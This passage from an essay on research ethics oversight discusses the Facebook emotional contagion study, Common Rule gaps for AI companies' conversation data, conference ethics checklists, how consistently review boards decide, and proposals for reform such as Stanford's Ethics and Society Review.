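| Interviews users | Yes |

The guidance formally covers only research with HHS support, but universities also use it as their own standard. Michigan State University typically applies it to non-exempt research on human subjects, and adds that the test is whether someone is acting for the university, regardless of location. A professor who labels transcripts in a company's office as part of a university job engages the university in the research, while one who does the same work as a private consultant may not.

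This test depends on who deals with the participants and their data, not on who planned the study. That makes sense for a statistician who only checks a table of totals, since a second review would protect nobody. It works less well for a scientist who plans an experiment on the public and has a company carry it out.

### The Facebook experiment

Facebook ran its "emotional contagion" experiment for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both been at Cornell during the experiment. A month later, Verma, the editor-in-chief, set out the journal's reservations about the paper in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014).

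The researchers wanted to know whether moods can spread through text alone. For 689,003 people who viewed Facebook in English, they changed which friends' posts appeared in the News Feed, the main page of updates. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages.

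Hiding emotional posts also shortens a feed, which might affect people by itself. Each group therefore had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so hiding a tenth of those posts removed about 4.7% of the feed, and the matching control feeds lost the same share. Negative words appeared in 22.4% of posts, so the control feeds for that group lost 2.2%.

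When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in 1,000, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06. None of these effects exceeded 0.02 standard deviations, so they were even smaller than the effect of the covert chatbots in the study by Velez and colleagues. A more noticeable change was that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less.

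Word counts can't show how anyone felt, since someone can write a gloomier post without being sadder. A tiny average effect doesn't rule out a strong effect on a few people. The paper gives only one condition for inclusion, viewing Facebook in English, so the sample may have included teenagers and people with depression. No one in the sample had agreed to this particular experiment, but the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent.

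Accounts differ on what Cornell's board did. Susan Fiske, the editor, said that the board had approved Hancock's part, and according to Retraction Watch she was relying on the authors' letter. Cornell said that its board had found no review necessary. In a statement that *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces, the university said that Hancock had access only to results, never to data, and so wasn't directly engaged in human research. It said the Cornell researchers' part was limited to initial discussions, analysing the results and helping to write the paper. The Facebook paper credits all three authors with designing the research, but only Kramer with carrying it out and analysing the data.

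Cornell's decision fits the HHS guidance even if Hancock and Guillory helped design the experiment, because design alone doesn't make a university engaged in the research. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy didn't require Cornell to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*.

The result is still odd. If Hancock had hidden the posts himself, users would have seen the same feeds, but Cornell would have been engaged in the research because he would have been manipulating people's surroundings for it. A board could then have asked the researchers to leave out minors and tell users about the study afterwards. It might well have approved the study without prior consent, since a warning could have changed what people wrote.

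PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, but this added no protection. Verma explained that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule didn't stop the authors from using them. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish the paper. In the note, which left the paper in place, Verma nonetheless called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

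Meyer and other scholars defended the study in *Nature*, warning that "vitriolic criticism" could have "a chilling effect on valuable research", according to IU McKinney School of Law. They had a point about publication, because Facebook continually tests changes to the News Feed and outsiders learn most about a test when someone publishes it. If publishing brings more trouble than experimenting, companies have a reason to keep their results to themselves. That is a reason to avoid punishing publication, but it doesn't count against reviewing experiments before they start.

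### AI companies and their users' conversations

Companies that run chatbots are now in much the same position as Facebook was, and the text they hold can be more personal than a status update. If such a company uses its own staff and money to study its users' conversations, the Common Rule doesn't require an outside board to review the study. The company may have internal reviewers, but the rule doesn't require it to disclose who they were, what they asked or whether they could have stopped the work. Fiske thought Facebook had reviewed the 2012 experiment "in some unspecified way", and readers of an AI company's research may learn no more than that.

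One safeguard is to have software process the conversations instead of staff. Facebook did this in 2012, when a word-counting program classified the posts and no researcher saw the text. This protects users from curious employees, but it doesn't address manipulation of users or inferences about them. A program can label someone's conversations as showing signs of depression and attach the label to their account without anyone reading the conversations.

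A company that works with a university doesn't necessarily need a board's review. If the company sends its academic partners only totals, it protects users' privacy, but the university isn't engaged in the research and so doesn't have to review it. If the company sends identifiable transcripts, the university probably has to review the study, but more people see what users wrote. The company could share only totals and still ask an outside board to review the study.

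The Common Rule doesn't require a privately funded company to get a board's approval before publishing what people told its chatbot, even though those people may be identifiable. Lermen and colleagues were able to name some of the people in interviews that Anthropic released.

To judge a company's study of conversations, a reader needs to know whether users could decline to take part, whether the company changed what they saw, and whether anyone outside the project had the power to refuse it. A company can describe its privacy software in detail without answering any of these questions.

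### Federal oversight since 2025

Steinbrook (2025) reported in *Outrage of the Month* that OHRP, the federal office that could update the 2008 guidance for this kind of research, was down to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full strength. He was writing for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. He also expected university boards to lose income as the government cancelled research grants and paid less towards overheads.

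HHS ended SACHRP, its advisory committee on human research protections, on 31 March 2025. A committee meeting planned for 19 March never took place, according to *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025). Bourque and Hesse, both lawyers, noted that the members were volunteers, so closing the committee would save the government almost nothing.

HHS disbanded 77 advisory committees that year, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. These figures come from a *Nature* analysis that Scientific American reprinted as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard replied that the department was following a White House order to end unnecessary committees. She said the old committees had "allowed the United States to remain the sickest developed nation" despite enormous spending, and that HHS would convene committees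 as necessary. Her reply defends the closures in general but doesn't explain why HHS no longer needed advice on research ethics.

Scientists have formed unofficial replacements for some of the closed panels. Members of the Census Bureau's former scientific committee set up an independent version that publishes recommendations. PRIM&R, a professional body for people who work in research ethics, offers only an archive of SACHRP's past work, *SACHRP Committee*. Boards can still use SACHRP's 2022 opinion on AI, but the archive doesn't provide guidance on new questions.

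The Common Rule remains in force, so boards have the same legal duties as before. HHS is considering a revision that would clarify the rule's terms and widen its exemptions. For studies of online text, the clearer terms could matter more, but until HHS provides them, each board has to interpret the rule for itself.

### What conferences ask

Machine-learning researchers present much of their work at conferences, where volunteers review the papers. Conferences can reach people whom the Common Rule doesn't cover, because companies and independent researchers also want to publish there.

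Authors who submit to NeurIPS complete a checklist. One item covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or an equivalent body. Authors answer yes, no or "NA" (not applicable) and add a short justification. Under the instructions, "NA" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. The instructions leave it to each country and institution to determine when approval is necessary.

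*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood et al., 2024) compares the policies of several conferences. The NeurIPS code of ethics requires authors to follow their institution's procedures if researchers or a technical system interact directly with participants. If no formal process exists, authors can arrange an informal one, such as a review by peers. Scraping a forum involves no interaction, so this requirement doesn't cover it.

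ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences, has a checklist with more questions about data. Authors must say where their data came from and what justifies using it, such as a research licence or the consent of the people who created the data. They must also consider whether they are using existing datasets as intended, and report whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt.

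ICWSM, a conference on social media research, has a similar checklist. Its first question is whether the research can advance science without, for example, violating privacy norms or perpetuating unfair profiling. Later questions cover consent, identifying information and the storage of data. An author who scraped posts therefore has to answer questions about the people who wrote them, even if no board reviewed the study.

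USENIX Security, a computer security conference, requires an ethics section in every submission. Its guidelines say that board approval isn't enough, because boards may not understand security research. The conference can reject a paper for neglecting possible harm, even if the science is sound.

When a reviewer flags an ethical problem, a conference can leave it to the ordinary reviewers, pass it to the senior researchers who oversee them, or send it to a separate ethics committee. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review have both tried a separate committee, and Cranor and colleagues recommend one because it can include experts in privacy, philosophy and research on people. The committee can work after the scientific review, and the conference can accept a paper on condition that the authors fix the problem. The process still depends on an ordinary reviewer noticing a problem, and a reviewer who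 sees "NA" beside the question about ethics boards has little reason to look further.

### How public data becomes "not applicable"

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why language models refuse harmless requests. The researchers, three of whom are at the Chinese company Baidu, analysed the models' internal workings and the repetitive wording of published safety datasets. They answered "NA" because the study involved "only computational analysis of public data, with no human participants". That seems reasonable for their study, but a team that scraped a depression forum could give the same justification word for word.

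In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same answer for a dataset of 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The posts include images and comments, and the team labelled 612 of them as covert advertisements. They wrote in the checklist that their work posed no potential risks to human participants and that "no IRB or ethics review was necessary".

The team's answer that the study involved no crowdsourcing or human subjects in the conventional sense is doubtful for several reasons. The team disclosed that five students labelled the posts for $5 an hour. The labels could also hurt the people who wrote the posts. The paper describes covert advertising as illegal in many countries, including China, so a label can amount to an accusation, and some labels are probably wrong because the annotators scored 94% on test questions. The researchers collected the posts through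 three newly created accounts, so a board that applied the University of Maine's log-in test might have wanted to know more.

The team didn't collect usernames, and it used software to mask names, phone numbers, email addresses and faces. It then checked a random sample of 30 posts by hand and found no personal details that the software had missed. But that sample is weak evidence about all 4,992 posts. If 9.5% of them (about 474) still contained such details, there would be a 5% chance (0.905^30) of finding none in the sample. Searching for a post's remaining text might also lead back to the original.

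Another answer suggests that authors may not give the checklist much thought. Zheng and colleagues mentioned "generating adversarial prompts in several attack methods" when asked how they had used language models. That is hard to connect with a paper about spotting advertisements, and it may have come from another paper's checklist.

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, were much more careful with a more sensitive subject. They took 17,341 posts from five Reddit forums about recovery from opioid use, had GPT-4 write replies, and examined whether the replies followed the forums' norms. A federal grant partly funded the work, so it didn't fall outside the Common Rule the way Facebook's experiment did. The researchers wrote that the study didn't count as human-subjects research under their IRB's guidelines, because they used public data and had no contact with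 the posters. They don't say whether they or the board made that decision.

The team also acknowledged that ethics goes beyond what a board requires, paraphrased the posts it included in the paper, and warned that reading such material could distress the people who rated it. A reviewer could still usefully have asked what data the team sent to outside language models. The team wrote in its ethics statement that it didn't share raw or personally identifiable data with these services, but according to an appendix, each prompt to GPT-4 contained the original post exactly as it appeared in the dataset. Both can be true if whoever prepared the dataset had already removed the identifying details, but the exact wording of a post about addiction might still be traceable.

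### Whether conference review comes too late

Cranor and colleagues, writing for the Computing Research Association, want conferences to require authors to use an ethics board if they have access to one and their study qualifies. Authors would also have to document this in the paper. Those without a board could ask someone outside the project to question their plans. Authors who reuse old data would have to discuss consent, because a person may agree to one use and not another. Conferences would also publish the number of ethics reviews and their general outcomes.

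Requiring board review for studies that qualify would probably not have changed the RedNote or opioid papers, because their authors believed their studies didn't qualify. Requiring a discussion of consent would have more effect, since it would apply to reused data whether or not the Common Rule counts anyone as a human subject.

The main objection to conference review is that it happens after the work is finished. PNAS received the Facebook paper 21 months after the experiment, when it was too late to let anyone opt out. In Zurich, where the ethics committee could only advise, the researchers had finished posting before they wrote their draft. Rejecting a paper doesn't delete scraped posts or undo a model's training. Researchers can also post the paper and its data online without any conference's approval, and Cranor and colleagues concede that such preprints are a gap in their plan.

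Conference review comes too late for experiments that manipulate people, which need review beforehand. It can still help with studies of existing text, because much of their risk comes from releasing the data or the model. If a team hasn't yet released either, a conference can make acceptance depend on better masking, a search test or controlled access. Researchers who expect such conditions may also consult a board or a forum's moderators before their next project, though it is uncertain how often this happens.

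More ethics review would mean more work for volunteers, and Cranor and colleagues warn that review can delay decisions and that reviewers could abuse it to hold up papers they dislike. Requiring formal approval would also be hardest on researchers who have no board. Conferences could avoid most of these problems by asking authors who answer "NA" to state whether people wrote or labelled any of their data, who decided that no review was necessary, and whether anyone could trace the released text to its writers. Authors could do this in three sentences, which would give reviewers specific claims to check.

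## How consistently and competently boards decide

Researchers who work with data about people often complain that ethics boards handle such studies badly. They may mean that boards disagree with one another, that board members don't understand the technology, or that many studies never reach a board. These problems are easy to confuse. Boards could agree with one another because they all misunderstand a study in the same way, and technical expertise on a board doesn't help with studies that are never submitted.

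Research on how boards review data studies relies mainly on surveys and interviews in which board members and researchers describe their own work, whereas observers have sat in on the meetings of medical boards.

### How much boards disagree

For *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, Zimmer and Chapman (2020) surveyed 77 members of US boards, most of them at universities, between November 2018 and July 2019. Respondents read short descriptions of 11 hypothetical studies and predicted how their own board would classify each one. Between 40 and 46 people answered for each study. The table shows six of the results, rounded to whole percentages.

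| Hypothetical study | Not human subjects | Exempt | Expedited review | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse another researcher's de-identified collection of tweets about a political event | 57% | 28% | 13% | 2% |
| Copy newspaper comments by hand, within the site's terms, to study individuals' political views | 57% | 23% | 16% | 5% |
| Scrape newspaper comments, against the site's terms, to predict an election | 28% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
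| Scrape an open health forum and combine the posts with tweets to predict mental health conditions | 27% | 20% | 17% | 37% |
| Collect dating-site photographs through a fake profile to predict sexual preference | 7% | 4% | 22% | 67% |
| Combine students' mental health records with their social media activity, with consent | 0% | 0% | 43% | 57% |

The health forum study most resembles the hypothetical depression study, and respondents disagreed widely about it. Of the 820 possible pairs among the 41 people who answered, only 209 (25%) chose the same category, about as many as if everyone had picked one of the four categories at random.

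That comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because "exempt" and "not human subjects" usually have the same practical result. If these two categories count as one answer and the two levels of review as another, at least two-thirds of respondents agreed on nine of the 11 studies. The exceptions were the health forum study, where 19 people expected little or no review and 22 expected one of the two levels of review, and the scraped newspaper comments, where the split was 19 to 21. Board members therefore mostly agree on the easy cases, which do not include the depression study.

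The two newspaper studies suggest that terms of service are one source of disagreement. A third of respondents expected a full board review when scraping broke the site's terms, but only 5% did when researchers copied comments by hand and broke no terms. Yet the hand-copying study looked at individuals' political views, which seems more intrusive than the scraping study's forecast based on totals. Respondents may have treated a breach of the terms as a danger to the commenters. The studies also differed in other ways, so the terms may not explain the whole gap. Zimmer and Chapman note that people who reached opposite conclusions about the scraped comments cited the terms as a key reason.

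The survey has serious limits. The respondents were individuals making predictions, whereas a real board would discuss the case and ask for more detail, such as what the health forum team meant by "potentially identifying information". The revised Common Rule also took effect in January 2019, partway through the survey, so some respondents may have had the old exemptions in mind.

A 2017 study by Jessica Vitak and colleagues surveyed staff at 59 US boards and found no consensus on which social computing projects need review, according to Pennekamp and colleagues. In Britain, *The Ethics Ecosystem* reports that committee members disagreed about the risks of social media research and whether it needs consent. They decided case by case, and often found the available guidelines deliberately vague. Universities' written policies on public posts also conflict, so members who follow their own institution's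 policy will still disagree with members elsewhere.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. The Common Rule leaves each board to weigh risks against benefits, and careful boards can weigh them differently. Disagreement about whether a study involves human subjects at all is harder to defend, because that is a question about what a federal rule means, and a team shouldn't be able to avoid the rule by moving to another university.

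Researchers probably wouldn't agree with one another more than boards do either. Vitak and colleagues separately surveyed 263 researchers who use online data and found that they, too, disagreed about ethical practices. The researchers' discipline, methods and workplace didn't explain the differences. Filling a board with people from the relevant field might therefore make it better informed without making its decisions more predictable.

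### What board members know

Only 25% of Zimmer and Chapman's respondents agreed that their board's members were well versed in the technical side of "pervasive data", meaning the detailed personal information that platforms, phones and wearable devices collect. More than half disagreed. A larger share, 47%, agreed that members were well versed in ethics.

A board probably can't judge the ethics of these studies well without understanding the technology. A member who cares a great deal about privacy may still approve the release of 200,000 "anonymous" posts if they don't know how easily a search engine can trace a quotation. Zimmer and Chapman suggest that boards may be overconfident, but they didn't test anyone's knowledge.

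About 70% of respondents said that their institution gave board members no specific training on the ethics of such data, and only four of 59 said that their board had a checklist, policy or set of guidelines for it. This had apparently changed little in a decade. Relias Media's *Internet research raises institutional review boards* describes a survey with more than 300 responses, based on data from 2007 and 2008. Under 8% of boards in that survey had such tools for internet research, and another 17% were developing them.

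The staff whom Vitak and colleagues surveyed were more positive. Zimmer presented the results at a federal workshop, and Evans reports that 55% thought their board was well versed in the technical aspects of collecting online data and 57% thought it had the expertise to keep up with changes in technology. The two surveys had different respondents, and "online data" is a more familiar subject than data from phones and sensors, so the fall from 55% to 25% doesn't show that boards got worse.

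*Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) reports interviews with 15 members of health research ethics committees in Tanzania and 10 heads of the offices that support them. The interviews, held between October 2023 and June 2024, covered 10 of the country's 17 registered committees. The interviewees thought their committees had sound general procedures but lacked expertise in AI. One office head said staff could check that the forms were complete, but that judging whether an algorithm was fair or biased was "beyond our capacity". Another said the committee had no system for checking datasets or monitoring what a model produced.

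These committees often ask outside experts for help, which the Common Rule also allows. An expert can supply the knowledge a committee lacks for a particular study, but consulting one takes time, and applications pile up when no expert is available. Haule and colleagues relied on interviews and didn't observe any reviews, so they can't show how often a committee missed a real problem.

For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), Amin, Athar and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 26 researchers in a European group that studies internet traffic and infrastructure. Several thought ethics boards couldn't assess their work. One described a board that was set up for medicine and other research on people and had no computer scientist on it. Another said the doctors on these boards mostly ask whether anyone might die.

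One interviewee cited an earlier study that tested for censorship by making people's web browsers try to load blocked sites. In some countries, a record of such a visit could put the person in serious danger. The interviewee said the board looked for the kinds of harm that psychology experiments cause and found none. If so, the board failed because it didn't understand what the software did. But this is a critic's account of another team's review, and the interviewees all belonged to one group, so they may have heard the same stories.

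A well-known case from computer security is harder to classify. Researchers tested whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software by trying it on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The developers who checked the proposed changes hadn't consented to take part. As Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers approached their university's board only after a conference's reviewers advised them to. The board decided the work wasn't human-subjects research. A leading conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after strong criticism.

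The board may have misunderstood the experiment. Or it may have understood it well and concluded that the researchers were studying how a project checks code, not the people who check it, which is similar to what Kaushik and colleagues conclude about most crowdworkers. In that case, having a computer scientist on the board might not have changed the decision, because the problem lay in the definition of a human subject.

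Technical knowledge also has limits. One of the internet researchers described a scan that overwhelmed a badly configured router and cut off everyone who depended on it. The specialists on the team hadn't foreseen this. Another interviewee doubted that a board could judge risks that people in the field struggle to judge.

### Studies that never reach a board

Nobody keeps a central list of the studies that researchers decide not to submit for ethics review, so the usual substitute is to count how many published papers mention a review.

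Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched the main publications in language processing for phrases such as "review board" and "ethics committee". Fewer than 0.8% of papers published since 2006 reported seeking approval, and fewer than 1.3% of those published since 2016. They then read 58 of the papers closely to see what the approval was for. Some papers fell into more than one category:

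- 24 collected new data, often directly from people
- 20 had people annotate data
- 12 ran user studies
- 7 scraped data from websites or social media
- 1 reused and further annotated an existing dataset

Most of these teams had some contact with people, as one would expect under the Common Rule. Reusing data is very common in the field, yet only one paper reported approval for it. Even work on social questions rarely mentioned ethics review. At the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 3 of the 24 papers in the computational social science track mentioned it.

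These counts are dated because they end in 2020, before the field's conferences began routinely asking authors about ethics review. Santy and colleagues expected the new questions to raise awareness.

Nicholas Proferes and colleagues reviewed 727 studies that used Reddit data. Pennekamp and colleagues report that only 13.9% of the studies mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption, while 28.5% quoted users word for word and 9.4% gave identifiable usernames. About 207 studies therefore quoted users and only about 101 mentioned review, so more than 100 quoted users without mentioning review. Most of these studies may have complied with the Common Rule, but some of the quotations were probably traceable.

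The newest counts cover other parts of computing. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from four leading computer security conferences in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839, many of which dealt with theory or system design. But of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 99 (85%) mentioned a board's approval. In nine papers, the researchers explained that they had wanted approval but had no board to ask.

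The rate was much lower in research on data visualization. In *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, Besançon and Isenberg (2026) checked 255 papers from the field's main conference in 2024 and 2025. Of the 189 that involved human participants, only 26 (14%) reported both informed consent and either ethics approval or an exemption. The publisher requires authors to report both or explain why they are missing.

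The counts behind the 85% and 14% figures measure different things. Besançon and Isenberg required a statement about consent as well as approval, and they counted any feedback from people outside the team as human participation, so a paper in which two colleagues commented on a chart would qualify. Both counts deal mainly with studies in which researchers meet or recruit people, so they provide little evidence about teams that download text.

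### What a missing statement means

A paper that doesn't mention ethics review may still have had one, as Besançon and Isenberg know from experience. After Besançon exposed missing and reused approvals at a medical research institute, people began to scrutinize his own papers, some of which had no ethics statement. Publishers and institutions investigated and cleared the work. In some cases the researchers had followed the required procedures but hadn't reported it, and in others no procedure had existed. Inria, the French institute where Isenberg works, had no specific process for such studies until fairly recently.

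Santy and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that someone who had gone through a board's review would fail to mention it. They based this on their own experience and conversations with other researchers. This assumption may hold in language processing, where review was rare enough to be worth mentioning, but the visualization papers show that it isn't a safe one.

A statement of ethics approval doesn't prove that a board reviewed the study properly. At the medical institute that Besançon helped to investigate, one approval number appeared in more than 248 papers, which covered different populations and countries. An audit that only searched for the words "ethics committee" would have counted all of them as reviewed.

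A low rate of papers mentioning review can also be correct. Many papers on language processing use no information about identifiable people, and most boards don't treat public posts as involving human subjects. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers, of which 700 use news articles, dictionaries or computer-generated text. Another 200 use public posts that the researchers' boards would consider outside the rule, and 60 involve people only as workers paid to tag sentences. The other 40 need a board's attention, so the correct rate is 4%. If 13 papers mention review, the shortfall is 27 papers rather than 987.

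These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real shortfall without sorting papers by what the researchers did. Sri Ramulu and colleagues did some of this sorting and found that 85% of the papers with human subjects mentioned approval, compared with 52 of the other 1,038 (5%). This is roughly the pattern to expect under the rules. Hawkins and Mittelstadt's comparison of behavioural studies is also more informative than a simple count, because it takes account of what the researchers did.

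Studies go without board review for different reasons. A team may have correctly decided that the rule doesn't apply, in which case only a change to the rule would make the study subject to review. It may have misjudged its own work, as the Linux researchers arguably did before their reviewers intervened. Or it may have no board to review the study. One security researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they had no access to a board and no money to pay for an outside one. Researchers in industry can have the same problem, and some solve it by working with a university. In Santy and colleagues' count, only 1 of 841 papers from companies mentioned review, compared with 52 of 7,730 from universities. Companies may run fewer studies with people, so this gap doesn't show how many companies skipped a review they needed.

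Boards can also judge only what research teams tell them. One of the security researchers had seen colleagues give a board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Better-informed members would catch some of these omissions.

### Workload and delay

Boards are slow partly because some have little time for each proposal and others get little practice. Of the respondents who answered Zimmer and Chapman's question about workload, a third said their board saw more than 50 proposals with pervasive data a year, and half said theirs saw ten or fewer.

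Ethics committees in Tanzania have a more basic problem, a shortage of money. They rely partly on submission fees and pay members stipends for attending meetings, so a committee without funds can't meet regularly. One member said that some applications waited two to three months. Staff often have other duties, and AI studies require extra meetings and more messages to reviewers. Haule and colleagues argue that AI makes existing shortages worse. This is plausible, but they didn't compare review times for AI studies and other studies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

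Limited resources also make it hard to monitor studies after approval. One Tanzanian office head called it "nearly impossible" to follow how AI studies affect participants. Monitoring matters more for a model that researchers keep retraining than for a fixed questionnaire, because the version people eventually use may not be the one the committee approved.

Researchers in richer countries also complain of delays. A security researcher described waits of about three months as a common problem. One internet measurement project needed three submissions because the board first allowed the work only for a limited period and then extended the permission. This was probably a nuisance for the team, but it let the board see how the early scans had gone before allowing continuous ones, which seems sensible for a study with unpredictable risks.

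### Whether review improves studies

Boards can be useful even if their members know no more than the researchers. Clifton, in *Ethics Review Process as a Foundation for Ethical Thinking*, argues that boards bring in people who aren't invested in a project, which helps because excitement can blind researchers to its risks. Boards also make researchers think about problems before they start. One of the internet researchers also preferred that someone else weigh the risks and benefits, because a person interested in a topic is likely to be biased.

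Some researchers say review has helped them. In the interviews by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, one researcher said boards sometimes recommend improvements or ask for things the team hadn't thought about. Others found it reassuring to share responsibility for a decision. But all 24 interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics, so they may value review more than most of their colleagues do.

The evidence that boards change studies is firmer. Besançon and Isenberg cite work by Stair and colleagues on a clinical trial at several hospitals, where the boards asked for changes to the logistics, research process and consent forms. Such changes aren't necessarily improvements. Besançon and Isenberg also cite research showing that committees' requests vary widely and are rarely consistent. If one board insists on a change that another never mentions, either the first is asking for something unnecessary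 or the second has missed something.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 ethics reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they didn't compare risks and benefits. When studies posed more than minimal risk, the panels didn't address ways to reduce it in 21% of reviews.

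Boards with these habits would be little help to most studies of existing text, which have no consent form to correct. The useful questions for the depression team are what it will release and whether anyone could trace the posts. A board could ask them without special expertise, but it would have to spend its time differently from the panels that Lidz and colleagues observed. Those panels reviewed medical research, so boards that mostly review social science may behave differently.

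None of these studies measured whether review prevented harm. That would be difficult, because the harm from a released dataset may appear years later or go unnoticed. Some of the benefit also can't be seen in published papers, because a plan that a board persuades a team to abandon never becomes a paper. Comparing teams' applications before and after review would better show what boards contribute, especially if people who understood the data judged whether each change made the study safer.

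## Proposals for reform

Many data studies never reach an ethics board. Boards disagree about some of the studies they do review, and few of their members know much about the technology. Researchers and officials have proposed at least seven remedies. Most of the evidence for these remedies is participants' opinions, and nobody appears to have measured whether any of them prevents harm.

### Changing the definitions

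The most direct remedy is to redefine "private" and "identifiable" in the Common Rule, as SACHRP asked the health secretary to consider. Regulators could, for example, treat years of posts under one username as identifiable even if no name appears. More studies would then count as human-subjects research, and the rest of the rule could stay as it is.

A more radical version would replace these definitions with a test of foreseeable harm. A team would list what it planned to collect, infer and release, and describe who might be harmed, how badly, and how likely the harm was. If the risk exceeded that of daily life, a board would review the study even if the data were public. The hypothetical depression team would need review because it plans to release searchable posts about mental illness, but a team that counted the verbs in the same posts and published only totals would not.

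A university can interpret the definitions more strictly without waiting for regulators. In August 2025, the University of Washington reinterpreted "human subject" so that some AI research on de-identified data now needs review, because of the risk of re-identification. The guidance covers studies led by its medical school that recruit its patients or use its medical data. SACHRP had seen little "wiggle room" in the rule, but the university evidently judged that the rule allowed this reading. It is not known whether the extra reviews have caught any problems.

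China already has something close to a harm test. Its trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, cover research that uses personal data, as well as work that doesn't directly involve people or animals but may create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. The rules apply to companies as well as universities, and those doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a committee. Some projects, such as developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. A company that trained a model on a support group's messages would probably fall under these rules, though not under the American ones. But a danger of broad harm tests is that a government can count political influence as a harm, as the rule on public opinion illustrates.

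A harm test would also be hard to apply consistently. Board members in Zimmer and Chapman's survey split almost evenly over a study of an open health forum, even though the definitions they were using depend on facts. Predictions of harm leave more room for disagreement, and researchers wouldn't know in advance whether they had to apply for review.

Regulators could keep the current definitions and add a short list of features that trigger review, such as releasing people's exact words or attaching a health label to individual writers. A researcher can check for both of these without predicting anything. The change would lead to more applications, and a university could estimate how many by applying the triggers to the studies it classified last year as not involving human subjects.

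### A separate review for effects on society

Wider definitions would do little about group harm while the clause on long-range effects remains in force. Stanford University kept its IRB unchanged and created a second body, the Ethics and Society Review, in 2020. Researchers can't receive a grant from a participating programme until they complete this review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

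Applicants attach a statement to their grant proposal, typically about a page for a small grant. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and commit to specific ways of reducing them. The funding programme first selects proposals on merit. At least two panellists then read each selected proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a different discipline, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern. It clears some and asks other teams to respond, which may lead to further discussion. The panel then makes a recommendation to the funding programme, which makes the final decision.

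An ethics panel reviews projects before researchers have settled on their data and methods, whereas conferences review papers after the work is done. The panel also reviews studies with no human subjects. It reviews approved projects again each year, when researchers report on their grants.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. They questioned two of the 35 about using public data, such as tweets, from people who didn't know how researchers would use it. None of the research teams had brought this up.

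Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers behind the small projects and heard from 23 of the 35. Of these, 58% said the process had influenced their design. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. One team had reorganised its whole project around privacy. Another researcher thought the panel's advice on data collection might have changed the design, but it came after the data had been collected.

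Everyone surveyed was willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a response would do so only if required. The survey had no measurements from before the review for comparison. A few respondents had applied for the grant partly because of the ethics process, and they may have already cared more about ethics than their colleagues did.

Researchers' commitments to a review panel can achieve little. In one case, a team planned to build sensors that detect stress at work, and the panel worried about how employers might use them. The panel recommended the project after the researchers promised to explain the importance of their privacy features in every paper, but an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore the papers.

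By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter that Stanford's AI institute and scholars who run the review sent to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80%), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%), while loss of privacy came up in 45%. In one project, researchers building a tool to predict the toxicity of chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. The panel responded by developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

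These figures are counts of the risks people discussed and don't measure how much harm they avoided. The people who run the programme wrote the letter, and there appears to be no independent evaluation.

The review takes time and expertise. The letter acknowledges this and suggests that a national funder add one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of building a separate system. A university with fewer experts might still struggle. Review through a funder also misses researchers who don't need a grant, such as those who can scrape a forum at little cost.

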